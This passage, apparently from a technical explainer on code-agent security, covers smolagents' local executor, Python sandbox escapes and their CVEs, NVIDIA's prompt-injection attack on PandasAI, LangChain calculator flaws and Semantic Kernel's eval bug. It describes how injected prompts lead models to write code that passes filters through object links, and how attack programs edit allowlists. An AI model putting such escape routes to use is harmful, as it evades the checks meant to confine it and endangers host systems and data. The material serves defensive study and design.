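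The file-writing result is more convincing than the file-reading result, because a file on disk is easy to check, while the model could have invented a printed listing. The evidence against `json` is weaker than the evidence against pandas and numpy. The reading request allowed the model to use any of the three libraries, but the writing request allowed only pandas or numpy, and Williams does not report which ones the programs used. The standard `json` functions also work only on text or a file that is already open, whereas pandas and numpy can open files by name.

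Williams used small models and typed the requests directly, which is the best position an attacker could have. The test therefore provides little evidence of how often a strong model would follow instructions hidden in a spreadsheet. It does show that once a model had written such a program, LocalPythonExecutor's rules could allow it to run. The failures may have come from badly written programs as much as from the executor's checks.

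Reading files can expose passwords and customer data, and writing them can lead to remote code execution because the computer runs some files as programs. Suppose the sales assistant keeps its functions in `tools.py`, and a generated program overwrites that file. The next time the application starts, Python imports `tools.py` and runs the new contents in the ordinary interpreter, without LocalPythonExecutor's allowlist or other checks. Many development servers restart automatically when a source file changes, so this may happen within a second or two. Overwriting a startup script or a scheduled job can have the same effect.

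This works only if the application's account has permission to change the file and something later runs it. An administrator can prevent this by making the application's code read-only for the account that runs it, although generated code could still read whatever that account can read. Williams did not overwrite a working agent, so the last step is an inference from the test, but it relies only on how Python normally loads modules.

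### Choosing another executor

A developer can move generated code off the host with one more argument:

```python
agent = CodeAgent(tools=[load_orders], model=model, executor_type="docker")
```

Version 1.26.0 comes with four alternatives to the local executor, according to that version's edition of Hugging Face's *Python code executors*. Docker runs the code in a container, an isolated environment on a machine that the developer controls. E2B, Modal and Blaxel are companies that run the code in their own clouds. The developer selects an alternative with a short argument, but setting it up takes longer. Docker requires installing Docker itself and an add-on for smolagents. E2B requires an account, an add-on and a key, and the other two cloud services also require accounts.

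With any of the four, the application on the host still calls the model and keeps the agent's memory, but it sends each program to the isolated environment and gets back the output. Imankulov explains that the program runs there in a Jupyter kernel, the background process that executes code for Python notebooks. Protection then comes from the boundary around the kernel instead of a check on each node of the program.

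The same change alters the meaning of `additional_authorized_imports`. With the local executor, the setting lets a program import packages already on the host, whereas with Blaxel it lists the packages that smolagents installs in the remote virtual machine. Imankulov's news agent listed `httpx`, which makes web requests. This was reasonable because the requests came from a disposable machine. A developer who copied the agent without the lines that select Blaxel would be authorising web requests from the host, where passwords are stored.

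Isolation was also harder when one agent managed others. In April 2025, Hugging Face explained that the simple sandbox setting did not yet work for these applications. smolagents does not send secrets to the sandbox, so the managed agents had no credentials for calling a model. A developer could run the entire application and its credentials inside the sandbox, or keep using the local executor.

Version 1.25.0 offered a fifth alternative, a sandbox based on WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run compiled programs in isolation. This sandbox needed neither Docker nor a cloud account. Version 1.26.0 does not include it, which leaves Docker as the only isolated option that runs on the developer's own machine.

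### How the documentation changed

Hugging Face has described the local executor more and more cautiously but has kept it as the default. The table shows how the wording changed across releases, with dates from piwheels' *smolagents* page, which lists every version of the package.

| Release | Page | Wording on local execution |
|---|---|---|
| Early releases, winter 2024–25 | Hugging Face, tutorial | "more secure" than ordinary Python but "not watertight"; isolation is for the "extra cautious" |
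| After 1.9.2, February–March 2025 | Hugging Face, tutorial | "inherently risky"; isolation is the only secure way |
| 1.13.0, April 2025 | Hugging Face, tutorial | adds a list of threats, including prompt injection |
| 1.21.0, August 2025 | Hugging Face, announcement | "not fully isolated"; use a remote executor for untrusted code |
| 1.25.0, 14 May 2026 | Roucher, project description | "not a security sandbox" |
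| 1.25.0, 14 May 2026 | Hugging Face, reference page | "suitable for running untrusted code" |
| 1.26.0, 29 May 2026 | Hugging Face, reference page | "not a security sandbox" |

The early tutorial discussed the risk that somebody had trained the model to do harm, called this unlikely if the developer had chosen the model, and did not mention hostile text from outside. The April 2025 version does warn that a web page could inject instructions into an agent's memory and that someone could misuse an agent exposed to the public. Yet further down, it still claims that its examples of malicious code would require a poisoned model. In a test three months later, Williams got ordinary models to write programs that read and wrote files just by asking for them.

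In May 2026, the documentation for version 1.25.0 contradicted itself. Hugging Face stated in the project description that the executor must not serve as a security boundary, but stated in the reference pages that its restrictions made it fit for untrusted code. Hugging Face corrected the reference page in version 1.26.0, fifteen days later. Developers who read the earlier claim may never have seen the correction, and those on older versions may still be reading the uncorrected page.

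Version 1.26.0, the newest release that piwheels lists, did not change the default. Ten days after its release, Imankulov still described LocalPythonExecutor as smolagents' default executor. Snyk's *smolagents@1.26.0*, a page from another vulnerability database, still lists a code-injection flaw in that version.

The package's examples also conflict with its warnings. PyPI's *smolagents*, the project's package page, opens with a demonstration for version 1.26.0 that builds a `CodeAgent` with a web-search tool and names no executor. A command-line example for planning a trip to Japan turns on web search and authorises pandas and numpy, but also names no executor. Further down, the page has a warning against running untrusted code in LocalPythonExecutor. Code that a model writes after reading search results is untrusted, so a newcomer who copies either example runs untrusted code in LocalPythonExecutor,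 the default, despite the warning.

### The case for a local default

The local default lets a student install smolagents and have a working agent within minutes, without opening an account or installing Docker. Hugging Face correctly says that the stronger options take more effort to set up, and reports using the local executor for many purposes without observing any damage. For someone who asks an agent for the hundredth Fibonacci number, with no outside text and no extra imports, the risk is very small. Requiring a cloud account before the first example would probably lead some beginners to write a ten-line script built on `exec` instead, which would be less safe.

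However, the record of no damage is weaker evidence than it sounds. A framework's developers mostly run it on their own tasks, which nobody is attacking. A theft may also go unnoticed, as when the employee receives a correct ranking while the customer list is stolen.

The larger objection is that people keep defaults. A developer builds a working prototype on the local executor. When the company later opens it to resellers or connects it to a mailbox, the developer gets no error message saying that the local executor is no longer suitable. How much this matters depends on how many smolagents applications stay on the default, and the available evidence on that is only indirect. Hugging Face's own course widened the default imports without a warning, and its learners presumably did the same. Some developers have also mistaken the executor for a security boundary. Glama's *Safe Local Python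 Executor/Interpreter*, a directory entry for a tool built on LocalPythonExecutor, advertises "a secure sandbox environment" that needs neither Docker nor a virtual machine, which is nearly the opposite of what Hugging Face now advises.

CrewAI, another open-source agent framework, had a more cautious default. Its agents could run generated code only if the developer turned on `allow_code_execution`. The comparison is a little unfair to smolagents, because CrewAI's agents work mainly through tool calls and can do without generated code, whereas a `CodeAgent` has to run code to work.

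smolagents could get much of the same benefit by making `executor_type` compulsory. A beginner would type `"local"` and carry on as before. The word would then sit in the source file, where a colleague reviewing the application before its launch could see it and ask whether it was still the right choice. Existing programs that rely on the default would stop working until somebody added the argument, which is a real cost for a library with many users, though a small one for each of them.

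## Why restrictions inside the Python process fail

LocalPythonExecutor is one of many attempts to run untrusted Python safely inside an ordinary Python process. Researchers have published at least three escapes from it since 2025, and earlier attempts also failed. The common cause is that Python's objects are so closely connected that a program forbidden to name a dangerous function can often reach it from a harmless object.

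### Paths between objects

In Python, numbers, functions, modules and classes are all objects, and almost every object links to others. A value links to its class, which defines what the value can do. A class links to the classes it inherits from and to any that inherit from it. A module links to the modules it has imported, which is how `random` leads to `os`. A function links to the global variables of the file that defines it. Python deliberately exposes these links, a feature called introspection, because debuggers and testing tools depend on them.

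The links form a graph. Each object is a point, and an arrow runs from one object to another if a program that has the first can get the second. In ordinary Python, part of the graph for the sales assistant would look like this:

```text
generated program
├─ os                                                [blocked by name]
├─ random → os → run a system command
├─ load_orders → variables in its file → database password
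└─ any number → its class → ancestor of all classes → a class that starts programs
```

Checking import statements blocks only the first of these routes. The third doesn't involve `os`, because the password is already in memory and the code can reach it by following a few object references from a function that the developer deliberately supplied.

The restrictions are safe only if no path leads from any object that the program has at the start to any object that it must never get. In graph theory, a set of arrows whose removal leaves no such path is called a cut. The defender has to find a cut, because an attacker can succeed with a single path that the defender missed.

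Suppose there are 50 separate paths to something dangerous, and a careful developer has a 95% chance of finding and closing each one. If those chances are independent, the developer has a 0.95^50, or about 8%, chance of closing all 50. The true odds may be better, because real paths often share a reference between objects, and removing that reference can close many paths at once. But nobody knows how many paths a real Python process contains, and the number changes. Every library that a developer authorises adds objects and references, and a new version of Python can do the same. Python once included a module for restricted execution, `rexec`, which broke when the language added a new kind of class.

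### Three years of pysandbox

In 2010 a developer known as Tav wrote a sandbox that hid sensitive attributes from untrusted code and challenged Python's core developers to break it, but it was soon broken. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) describes an attempt to rescue the idea by adding more protections. Stinner released the result, pysandbox, in June 2010 and put it behind a chat bot that ran any Python code people sent. Most of the bot's users were hackers trying to escape the sandbox.

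After three months, people found a hole in Stinner's sandbox. A program could tamper with the sandbox's safeguards by modifying the dictionary where Python looks up its built-in functions. Stinner blocked the usual operations for removing items from a dictionary, but somebody promptly changed the same dictionary by another method. More holes followed seven months later. In 2013, a security challenge produced two escapes in less than a day. One used Python's syntax error reports, which quote the faulty line, to read files on the disk line by line. The other used an error report containing a link that led back to the trusted part of the application.

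Stinner fixed both and then gave up on the design. The file-reading escape was decisive because pysandbox had already blocked the functions that open files, yet a function meant for a different purpose could still read them. Ruling out every such case would mean auditing the whole core of Python, and two of its directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C code. Stinner concluded that the entire Python process has to run inside a sandbox enforced by something outside that process.

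In a forum discussion, *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities*, several other Python developers warn a newcomer against building a sandbox inside Python, some from experience. One advises, "Run the Python process in a sandbox, don't run a sandbox in Python". Another says that sandboxing Python as a language is feasible, but sandboxing CPython, the standard program that runs it, from the inside is not. CPython's designers assumed that whoever writes the code can be trusted, whereas JavaScript's designers expected browsers to run code from strangers.

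After several attempts by people who knew Python very well, nobody had a set of restrictions that lasted, and nobody had a way to check that a proposed set was complete. This history does not prove that a complete set is impossible. One forum participant objected that everybody called the task impossible without producing a single problem that could not be solved, and the objection has some merit, because Stinner did find a patch for most of the holes. Stinner replied that the sceptic should write a sandbox and ask other people to break it.

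### Text filters, syntax checks, blocklists and allowlists

Filters for generated code can examine the program's text, its syntax tree or the values it produces while running. They can use a blocklist, which lets unlisted items through, or an allowlist, which stops them.

A text filter searches a program for forbidden strings before it runs. This is the weakest method, because the text of a program does not reliably show which objects it will reach. A program can assemble a forbidden name from pieces or decode it from another string, so that the name never appears in the text. Filters also reject some harmless programs. One that searches for `os` will reject a program with a variable called `cost`. Agents that filter shell commands this way have the same weakness. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that a survey by the security firm Adversa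 AI found string-matching command filters inadequate in 10 of 11 agents.

A check on the abstract syntax tree (AST) avoids simple errors such as mistaking a comment for an import or `cost` for `os`. But if it runs before the program does, it can examine only names and operations, and cannot determine which object a name will refer to later. In 2016 another developer invited Python's core developers to break a design that analysed the tree and also replaced Python's function for looking up attributes. Stinner (2016), in *Challenge*, reported many problems with it. One was that Python objects usually store their attributes in a dictionary, so a program that obtains the dictionary can read the attributes without calling the replacement function.

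Checking values while the code runs, as LocalPythonExecutor does, is better still, because the check applies to the object itself, however the program obtained it. But the check needs a rule for deciding which objects are dangerous. If that rule is a blocklist, it will miss any dangerous object its developers didn't know about, whether in Python or in a library loaded in the process.

An allowlist is the sounder choice because a function that nobody thought about stays unavailable. But most allowlists in agent frameworks list names, such as modules the program may import, while safety depends on everything reachable from those names. An administrator who reads eleven harmless module names has not reviewed the modules those eleven import. Authorising pandas admits its file functions, as Williams demonstrated, along with many internal parts that analysts don't call.

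Some frameworks go further and remove Python's built-in functions. *EffGen* (2026), a paper on a framework for agents that use small models, describes running generated code in a namespace without them. `exec` restores the standard built-ins if the namespace has no entry for them, so the developer has to supply an empty one. Even then, the generated code has ordinary values with links to their classes. The paper acknowledges that attack routes remain and recommends a Docker sandbox for production.

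All of these filters have another weakness when they run inside the host process, because their own rules are Python objects in the same graph. The first hole in pysandbox led to such an object, as did later attacks on smolagents and the data-analysis library PandasAI.

### The smolagents record

LocalPythonExecutor combines most of these methods, and the maintainers have strengthened it several times. Snyk's *smolagents vulnerabilities* lists two code-execution flaws from the project's first weeks, both fixed in January 2025 in versions 1.4.0 and 1.5.0. Three better-documented escapes followed.

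| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | CVE published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5120 | before 1.17.0 | 1.17.0, 27 May 2025 | 27 July 2025 |
| CVE-2025-9959 | before 1.21.0 | 1.21.0, 7 August 2025 | by 3 September 2025 |
| CVE-2026-4963 | 1.25.0.dev0, and probably every release since 1.21.0 | no fix listed | 27 March 2026 |

CVE-2025-5120 arose because the old check examined only an expression's final result. An expression could use a forbidden object in an intermediate step and still pass if it returned a harmless value. According to NVD, an attacker could use allowlisted modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host.

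Several people seem to have found escapes around the same time. The bug-bounty site huntr paid $250 for the report behind CVE-2025-5120. Its page for the project, *huggingface / smolagents*, lists other reports of escapes from LocalPythonExecutor, which the site closed as duplicates or as informative.

CVE-2025-9959 involved dunder attributes, which a program can follow from a value to its class and then to other objects. smolagents already blocked direct access to these attributes. *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025), by the software security company JFrog, describes the check as incomplete because a program could still obtain them through an indirect lookup. An attacker could then follow the last route in the diagram above, starting from a function that did nothing. JFrog scored the flaw at 7.6 out of 10 and noted that an attacker would need prompt injection to get the model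 to write the program.

Version 1.21.0 closed this route by blocking calls to dunder methods. JFrog still advised developers not to use the local executor and suggested the WebAssembly executor instead, which smolagents has since dropped.

NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* describes the vulnerability as an incomplete fix of CVE-2025-9959 and names three affected places in the executor. Ordinary programs need a few dunder methods, so the maintainers exempted three from the block, the one that sets up a new object and two that turn an object into text. Eric-z (2026), in *HuggingFace smolagents 1.25.0.dev0 CWE-693*, points out that a program can define a class with its own versions of these methods. The exemption applies to a method's name, whatever code the method contains. Hostile code in such a method could reach the executor's list of authorised imports, add a forbidden module and then import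 it normally.

The third flaw was in an allowlist written by people who were fixing the second flaw and had every reason to be careful. The list had three entries, all methods that Python programmers use daily. According to NVD, the person who found the third flaw contacted the maintainers early and received no reply.

The code-injection flaw that Snyk lists for version 1.26.0 looks like the same one, so counting it as a fourth escape would be a mistake. Snyk does not link the two, but its description also involves a class with its own text-conversion method. It gives the affected range as 1.21.0 onwards, with no fixed version, and 1.21.0 is the release that introduced the exceptions.

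Snyk lists another flaw that involves no escape. If a developer authorises the web-fetching library `requests`, a generated program can use it to contact services inside the company's network that outsiders cannot reach. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates this as medium severity in version 1.24.0. The allowlist worked as configured, but the program had access to a dangerous object from the start, so blocking routes to such objects would not have helped.

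### The PandasAI case

PandasAI lets people ask questions about their data in plain language. A model turns each question into Python or SQL (a database query language), and the library runs the code. PandasAI had filters for generated code from early on, and its maintainers repaired them over time.

NVIDIA's AI red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, came across the library in a routine review of an internal analytics tool. The team first confirmed that the library sanitised generated code, meaning that it checked or altered a program to remove dangerous operations before running it. On closer inspection, the team found a way around this filter. The filter trusted certain libraries that had imported others it did not trust, so generated code could call functions in the untrusted libraries through the trusted ones. This is the same kind of route as the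 one from `random` to `os`, but through larger modules.

In the team's full attack, the request first had to get past an instruction that kept the assistant on its permitted topics. It then had to survive a preprocessing step that split the question into parts, and still lead the model to write a particular program. That program bypassed the code filter, and its system command was encoded, so a text search would not have found it. None of these obstacles confined the program once it ran.

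In the demonstration with a stand-in model, the hostile program also first added an entry to the filter's own list of permitted names. CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) confirms that the researchers got past import restrictions, jailbreak protections and allowed lists in PandasAI versions up to 2.4.3. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, traces the weakness to the library's implicit trust in the code the agent generates.

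The repair took a long time:

- **29 April 2023.** A researcher from outside NVIDIA publicly reports the initial problem.
- **August 2023.** Two CVEs appear, both with a severity score of 9.8. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39660* (2023) places one in the function that handles users' prompts. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39661* (2023) places the other in a function called `_is_jailbreak`, which was presumably there to detect such attacks.
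- **27 June 2024.** NVIDIA reports additional problems to the maintainers.
- **16 July 2024.** The maintainers release a first set of fixes, aimed at NVIDIA's demonstration.
- **22 October 2024.** NVIDIA brings in CERT/CC.
- **20 November 2024.** The maintainers confirm that their fixes stop the original demonstration.
- **25 November 2024.** NVIDIA sends a new demonstration that gets past them.
- **11 February 2025.** CERT/CC issues CVE-2024-12366.

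The maintainers' confirmation in November was probably accurate, since the original demonstration no longer worked. It took NVIDIA five days to supply another. A fix that blocks one demonstration removes one path, and rerunning the old attack to test that fix doesn't check the other paths.

The maintainers responded by adding a security setting with the levels "none", "standard" and "advanced", and an Advanced Security Agent that uses a language model to judge whether code is safe. NVIDIA considers such checks useful as an extra layer but still possible to bypass. The maintainers also released a sandbox extension, which moves the generated code out of the application's process. PandasAI's *Code Execution and Sandbox Environment* describes the sandbox as an isolated Docker container that runs offline.

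According to *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)*, a report submitted to the vulnerability database VulDB, PandasAI version 3 removed the old syntax-tree checks as part of the move towards Docker but left the sandbox off by default. Without the sandbox, generated code runs through plain `exec` with every built-in function available. If the report is right, a developer who upgrades from version 2 and changes nothing else loses the filter and gets no isolation in return. Removing a filter that can be bypassed makes sense only if the sandbox that replaces it is on by default.

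### What filters are good for

Filters still have some use. Models have learned from a great deal of code that imports `os`, so many generated programs will import it unnecessarily, and blocking the import may prevent accidental damage to a user's files. When Hugging Face introduced its check on values, it rightly said that the check would reduce accidental vulnerabilities but that local execution is never completely safe. NVIDIA likewise accepts that filtering for known bad patterns reduces opportunistic attacks. A crude attack spread across thousands of web pages may well fail against an agent with a decent filter, but the attacker could install smolagents and test attacks against it until one works.

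A more ambitious defence of restrictions is to make the language small enough to check completely. In the 2013 discussion of pysandbox, Glenn Linderman suggested that a restricted subset of Python, with a compiler that validates each program, might still be useful (quoted in Coghlan, 2013, *The pysandbox project is broken*). Such a language would be sound if every program the checker accepts stays within the stated limits, including programs nobody has thought of yet.

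Blocking every path to `os` is achievable for a very small language, such as one with only numbers, brackets and the four arithmetic operations, whose interpreter rejects everything else. Values in this language have no attributes, so an expression cannot use them to reach `os`, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading a page or two of code. The reviewer would still want limits on size and time. If the language also allowed powers, a very short expression could keep the processor busy for hours.

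The sales assistant could use a slightly larger language that can filter the orders, group them, add up amounts, compare years and sort the results. The interpreter would handle only numbers, text and dates, and `load_orders` would run before the program starts. The model could then answer the questions about the top five countries and the fastest-growing countries with at least a hundred orders. A developer would have to add operations before it could fit a seasonal forecast or make sense of a distributor's oddly arranged spreadsheet. Each new operation would need a review, because one that loads a table from any address could do harm, unlike one that sums a column.

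LocalPythonExecutor resembles this only in part. It interprets the syntax tree itself and has an allowlist of operations, but its programs handle real Python objects with all their links, and the three escapes depended on those links. Giving programs plain data instead would remove the links, along with much of the convenience that made code actions attractive. A program could no longer keep a pandas table in a variable and call whichever of its methods it needed.

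Restrictions on full Python can also make it hard to use. Each release of pysandbox made programs harder to write, and by the end a program could not delete an item from a dictionary in the usual way. Stinner judged it unusable for anything more complicated than a sum like `1+(2*3)`. A participant in the forum discussion of subinterpreters expected that making Python secure would require a massive rewrite and leave it hardly recognisable as Python.

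*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines by writing programs in a reduced form of Python. This form excludes unbounded loops and some ways of defining functions, and it permits only selected built-ins. Each program gets a single object for looking up drug information, behind a proxy that rejects requests for dunder attributes. If a program fails the checks or runs too long, the agent looks up the original question without a program. Validation rejected fewer than 1% of programs in the reported runs, and time limits ended fewer than 0.5% of lookups.

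These figures suggest that a narrow language can handle a narrow task with little loss of function. They do not measure security, because the programs came from ordinary use, and a good filter and a bad one would both reject few of them. The design still depends partly on blocklists for banned syntax and dunder names, and the same kind of name check failed in smolagents. The language can be called sound only if someone shows that no permitted operation lets a program reach the host through that one object.

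## What changes when fixed logic is handed to a model

Much of the work that people give to code agents follows a known, fixed procedure. Ranking countries by sales, for example, means adding up each country's orders and sorting the totals. A developer can write that procedure once as an ordinary function, which leaves no generated code to filter or contain. A code agent instead has a model write the procedure again for every question, then runs whatever code the model returns.

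In October 2025, NVIDIA listed the use of `exec` and `eval` on model output among the most serious and recurring problems its security testers find. Some developers first use these functions to draw charts, then use them for calculations, database queries and data analysis too. NVIDIA recommends parsing the model's reply to determine what the user wants, then mapping that to a predefined set of permitted functions.

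### Four properties of a fixed function

A fixed function can do only a limited set of things. `top_countries` reads orders, adds amounts and sorts. No choice of year or count will make it open a network connection, because it contains no code to do so. A code agent's next program may do anything in Python that the executor allows.

Developers can test a fixed function before release, for instance by comparing its totals with the company's accounts. They can also try sample questions on a code agent, but this tests only the programs written for those questions, which the application then discards. The agent writes a new program for each user's question, and the application runs it untested.

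Fixed logic also gives the same result each time it receives the same inputs. The sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers is 12 if the sequence starts at 0 and 20 if it starts at 1. Both conventions are defensible, but a fixed program always uses the same one, while a model may switch between runs. It may be just as inconsistent about whether refunds count as sales. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed programs with a model that handled every request directly. The fixed programs were fully reproducible, while the model was 95% reproducible even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness.

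An application built from fixed functions does not need a component that accepts new code at runtime. Python still runs the functions, but the developer can leave out the executor, which removes the sink.

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion based on reliability alone. It divides a workflow into deterministic steps, such as loops and branches, and probabilistic ones, such as summarising a text. In its example, an agent must fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. If the model decides every next step, it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A three-line loop visits all eight. The argument applies best to agents that request one tool call at a time, because a code agent can write the loop itself. That loop will run dependably, but nobody has checked whether it does the right thing.

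### The sales assistant built both ways

In a fixed version of the sales assistant, the model only fills in a country, a measure and a year:

```python
def sales_report(user, country, measure, year):
    if country not in COUNTRIES or measure not in QUERIES or year not in YEARS:
        raise ValueError("Unknown country, measure or year")
    if country not in user.permitted_countries:
        raise PermissionError("This user may not see that country")
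    return database.execute(QUERIES[measure], (country, year))
```

`QUERIES` holds five prewritten database queries, one for each measure, such as revenue or number of orders. Each has placeholders for the country and the year. The database receives the query and the values separately, so it treats every value as data, whatever characters the value contains. The application takes `user` from the login session, so nothing typed in the chat can change whose rights apply.

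With 50 countries, 5 measures and 10 years, the model can make 50 × 5 × 10 = 2,500 different valid calls. If each takes a twentieth of a second, a test can run them all in about two minutes and check every answer against the accounts. This function doesn't rank countries, so the company would also keep `top_countries`, which adds another 500 calls for 10 years and counts from 1 to 50.

The generated version will run any program the model can write. Suppose a program has a hundred places where the model could reasonably have chosen either of two options, such as two variable names or two ways of adding up the numbers. Those choices alone allow 2^100 programs, or about 10^30. Most are harmless variations on the same sum, but a tester can't check them all to find the ones that aren't.

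The table compares what an attacker who controls some of the model's input could do in the fixed and generated versions. It assumes the generated version runs through plain `exec` on the host and the fixed functions have no flaws of their own.

| Attacker's aim | Fixed version | Generated version |
|---|---|---|
| Get a wrong figure into an answer | Possible, through a valid call with the wrong country, measure or year | Possible |
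| See figures that the user has no right to see | Possible only if the function fails to check | Possible if the process can reach them |
| Add a false sentence or a harmful link to the reply | Possible if the model writes the reply | Possible |
| Slow the service or run up its costs | Possible, through many requests | Possible, perhaps with one program |
| Read the database password | Not possible | Possible |
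| Send the customer list to another server | Not possible | Possible if the host has network access |
| Change or delete files | Not possible | Possible wherever the process has permission |

The fixed version removes remote code execution, but the report can still be misused in ordinary ways. An employee might paste in a distributor's email and ask for the sales figure it mentions. A hidden instruction in the email could lead the model to request 2024 instead of 2025. The employee would then receive a real figure for the wrong year, which is hard to notice. The application can help by printing the country, measure and year it used beside each result.

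Unauthorised queries need a check inside the function, because a call for a rival reseller's territory looks as valid as any other. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe a customer who tries to return somebody else's order through a furniture shop's chatbot. They suggest asking for the customer's credentials at that point, or restricting the whole session to that customer's data. NVIDIA's 2023 post *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* proposes the stricter rule that each call run with the lowest privileges of anyone who contributed text to the prompt. If a manager pasted in a reseller's email, the assistant would show only what the reseller may see. This blocks the theft, but also some requests that the manager is entitled to make.

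Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an even tighter design, the action-selector pattern, in which the model translates a request into one or more predefined actions and never receives their results. In the sales assistant, the application would display the figures itself, so hostile text in the database could not reach the model. But the assistant could no longer explain a figure or use one result to decide what to look up next.

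### Calculators that ran Python

Arithmetic has some of the most settled procedures, yet handing it to a language model led to one of the first well-known cases of remote code execution through such a model. LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, included a component called LLMMathChain that answered mathematical questions asked in ordinary language, such as one about Fibonacci numbers. The component put the user's question into a prompt template, the model replied with Python code, and the component ran that code and returned the answer.

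NVIDIA showed that LLMMathChain's template did not keep the model to mathematics, though the design relied on it to do so. When NVIDIA's testers phrased the input as an order to produce particular code, the model produced it, and the component ran it with full access to Python. Anyone who could ask the calculator a question could therefore run commands on its host. In its demonstration, NVIDIA read the contents of a file.

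Somebody outside NVIDIA reported the flaw publicly on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not yet fixed it. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), published on 5 April, covers LangChain up to version 0.0.131. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The attack NVIDIA found no longer worked as of version 0.0.141.

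LLMMathChain then used numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions, which are all a calculator needs. But Miggo's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that numexpr's `evaluate` function passed its input to Python's `eval` without cleaning it first. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39631* (September 2023) gives this second flaw a score of 9.8, the same as the first. numexpr's maintainers added a check for dangerous characters in version 2.8.5, and LangChain's first repaired version was 0.0.308.

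A year later the same thing happened in a LangChain component for symbolic mathematics (formulas containing unknowns). Safety's *PyPI* (2024) attributes CVE-2024-46946 to a call that passed untrusted input to SymPy's `sympify` function. `sympify` also uses `eval` internally. Searching LangChain's own source for `eval` could have missed this call, because it was inside a library whose name doesn't suggest danger. Before relying on a function that "evaluates" or "parses" an expression, a developer has to find out how it does so.

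*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch et al., 2023, revised January 2025), a guide for companies and public authorities from the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), uses a nearly identical case to explain the danger. Users of a web application for complex calculations type a problem in ordinary language, a model writes code to solve it, and the application runs the code and returns the result. An attacker words the input so that the model writes code that encrypts a connected database or sends the attacker its contents. The example is hypothetical, but LLMMathChain had already worked this way. A calculator has no obvious need for a connected database, so disconnecting the database could prevent the worst of the damage without any change to the model or the code.

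*Who's Verifying the Verifier*, from the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, describes a system similar to the generated version of the sales assistant. A model writes pandas code to answer questions about the organisation's product ratings. One sample question was which lightweight snowblower had the highest overall rating, which has one right answer that a filter and a sort will find.

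Consumer Reports asked the security firm Include Security to review the prototype. The reviewers found that its LangChain component ran all but the last line of the generated code through `exec` and the last line through `eval`. A function whose name suggested it made the code safe only stripped spaces, the word "python" and some punctuation from around it. The component already had a CVE, and the official advice was to upgrade. But the upgrade only moved the component's code into a separate experimental package, where the reviewers found it was still exploitable. Consumer Reports then reassessed whether it needed a Python interpreter at all and began trying other approaches.

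### A hotel search that evaluated a city name

A model's output can reach a sink even when the model doesn't write a program. In May 2026, Microsoft described a vulnerability of this kind, CVE-2026-26030, in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. The model supplied one argument, and the framework inserted it into its own program.

Microsoft's researchers demonstrated the flaw with an agent that finds hotels. The hotels were in an in-memory vector store, which keeps records together with lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that a program can search for similar ones. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model made an ordinary tool call to `search_hotels` with the city set to "Paris". Before comparing meanings, the framework narrowed the list to hotels in that city. It did so by inserting the city name into a piece of Python text and passing the text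 to `eval`. For Paris, the text was:

```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

A `lambda` is a short function without a name. This one takes a hotel and checks whether its city is Paris. Quotation marks show where the city name begins and ends, but the framework did not handle quotation marks inside the name. Even an ordinary search for the Italian city of L'Aquila would have failed, because Python would read the apostrophe as the end of the name and the remaining letters as code. An attacker who could influence the tool call could replace those letters with working code.

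The framework's developers had foreseen the danger and added three protections. A validator parsed the text into an abstract syntax tree and rejected anything other than a `lambda`. It also searched the tree for dangerous names on a blocklist. Finally, `eval` ran the text with Python's built-in functions removed.

None of these defenses stopped Microsoft's researchers. Their code sat inside a valid `lambda`, so it passed the structural check. It used four names missing from the blocklist, including the method that loads a module and the one that runs a system command. It did not need the built-in functions, because it started from an ordinary Python value and followed the links from that value's class to a class that can import modules. The validator also failed to check names written in square brackets, which can sometimes reach the same things as the plain names and dotted attributes it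 did check, but the researchers did not need this gap. A single prompt opened the Windows calculator on the machine hosting the agent, a traditional harmless way to show that an attacker could have started any other program.

An application was vulnerable if an attacker could influence the agent's input and the agent's search used the in-memory store with its default filter. The repair has four layers:

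- An allowlist of syntax permits only safe constructions, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values.
- An allowlist of functions limits what the filter may call.
- A blocklist rejects the attributes that lead from a value to its class and onwards.
- A restriction on names permits only the `lambda`'s own parameter, `x` in the example.

Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) dates the fixed version, 1.39.4, to 10 February 2026. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) followed nine days later and advises anyone who cannot upgrade to avoid the in-memory store in production. It lists the severity as 10, while Wiz lists it as 9.9. Wiz's figure is probably right, since the individual ratings in MITRE's own record produce a score of 9.9.

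The new filter is far stricter than the old one, since three of its four layers are allowlists. But the checks apply to a filter written as code, so the framework apparently still evaluates one. Comparing two city names doesn't require that:

```python
def city_filter(city):
    return lambda hotel: hotel.city == city
```

Here a developer writes the comparison in advance, and Python receives the city as a value. Python treats an apostrophe in that value as an ordinary character, and hostile code as a city name that matches no hotel. The placeholders in `sales_report` separate code from data in the same way. Microsoft presumably used text because it is a convenient way to express filters with several conditions, but a developer can also build those filters by combining prepared comparisons.

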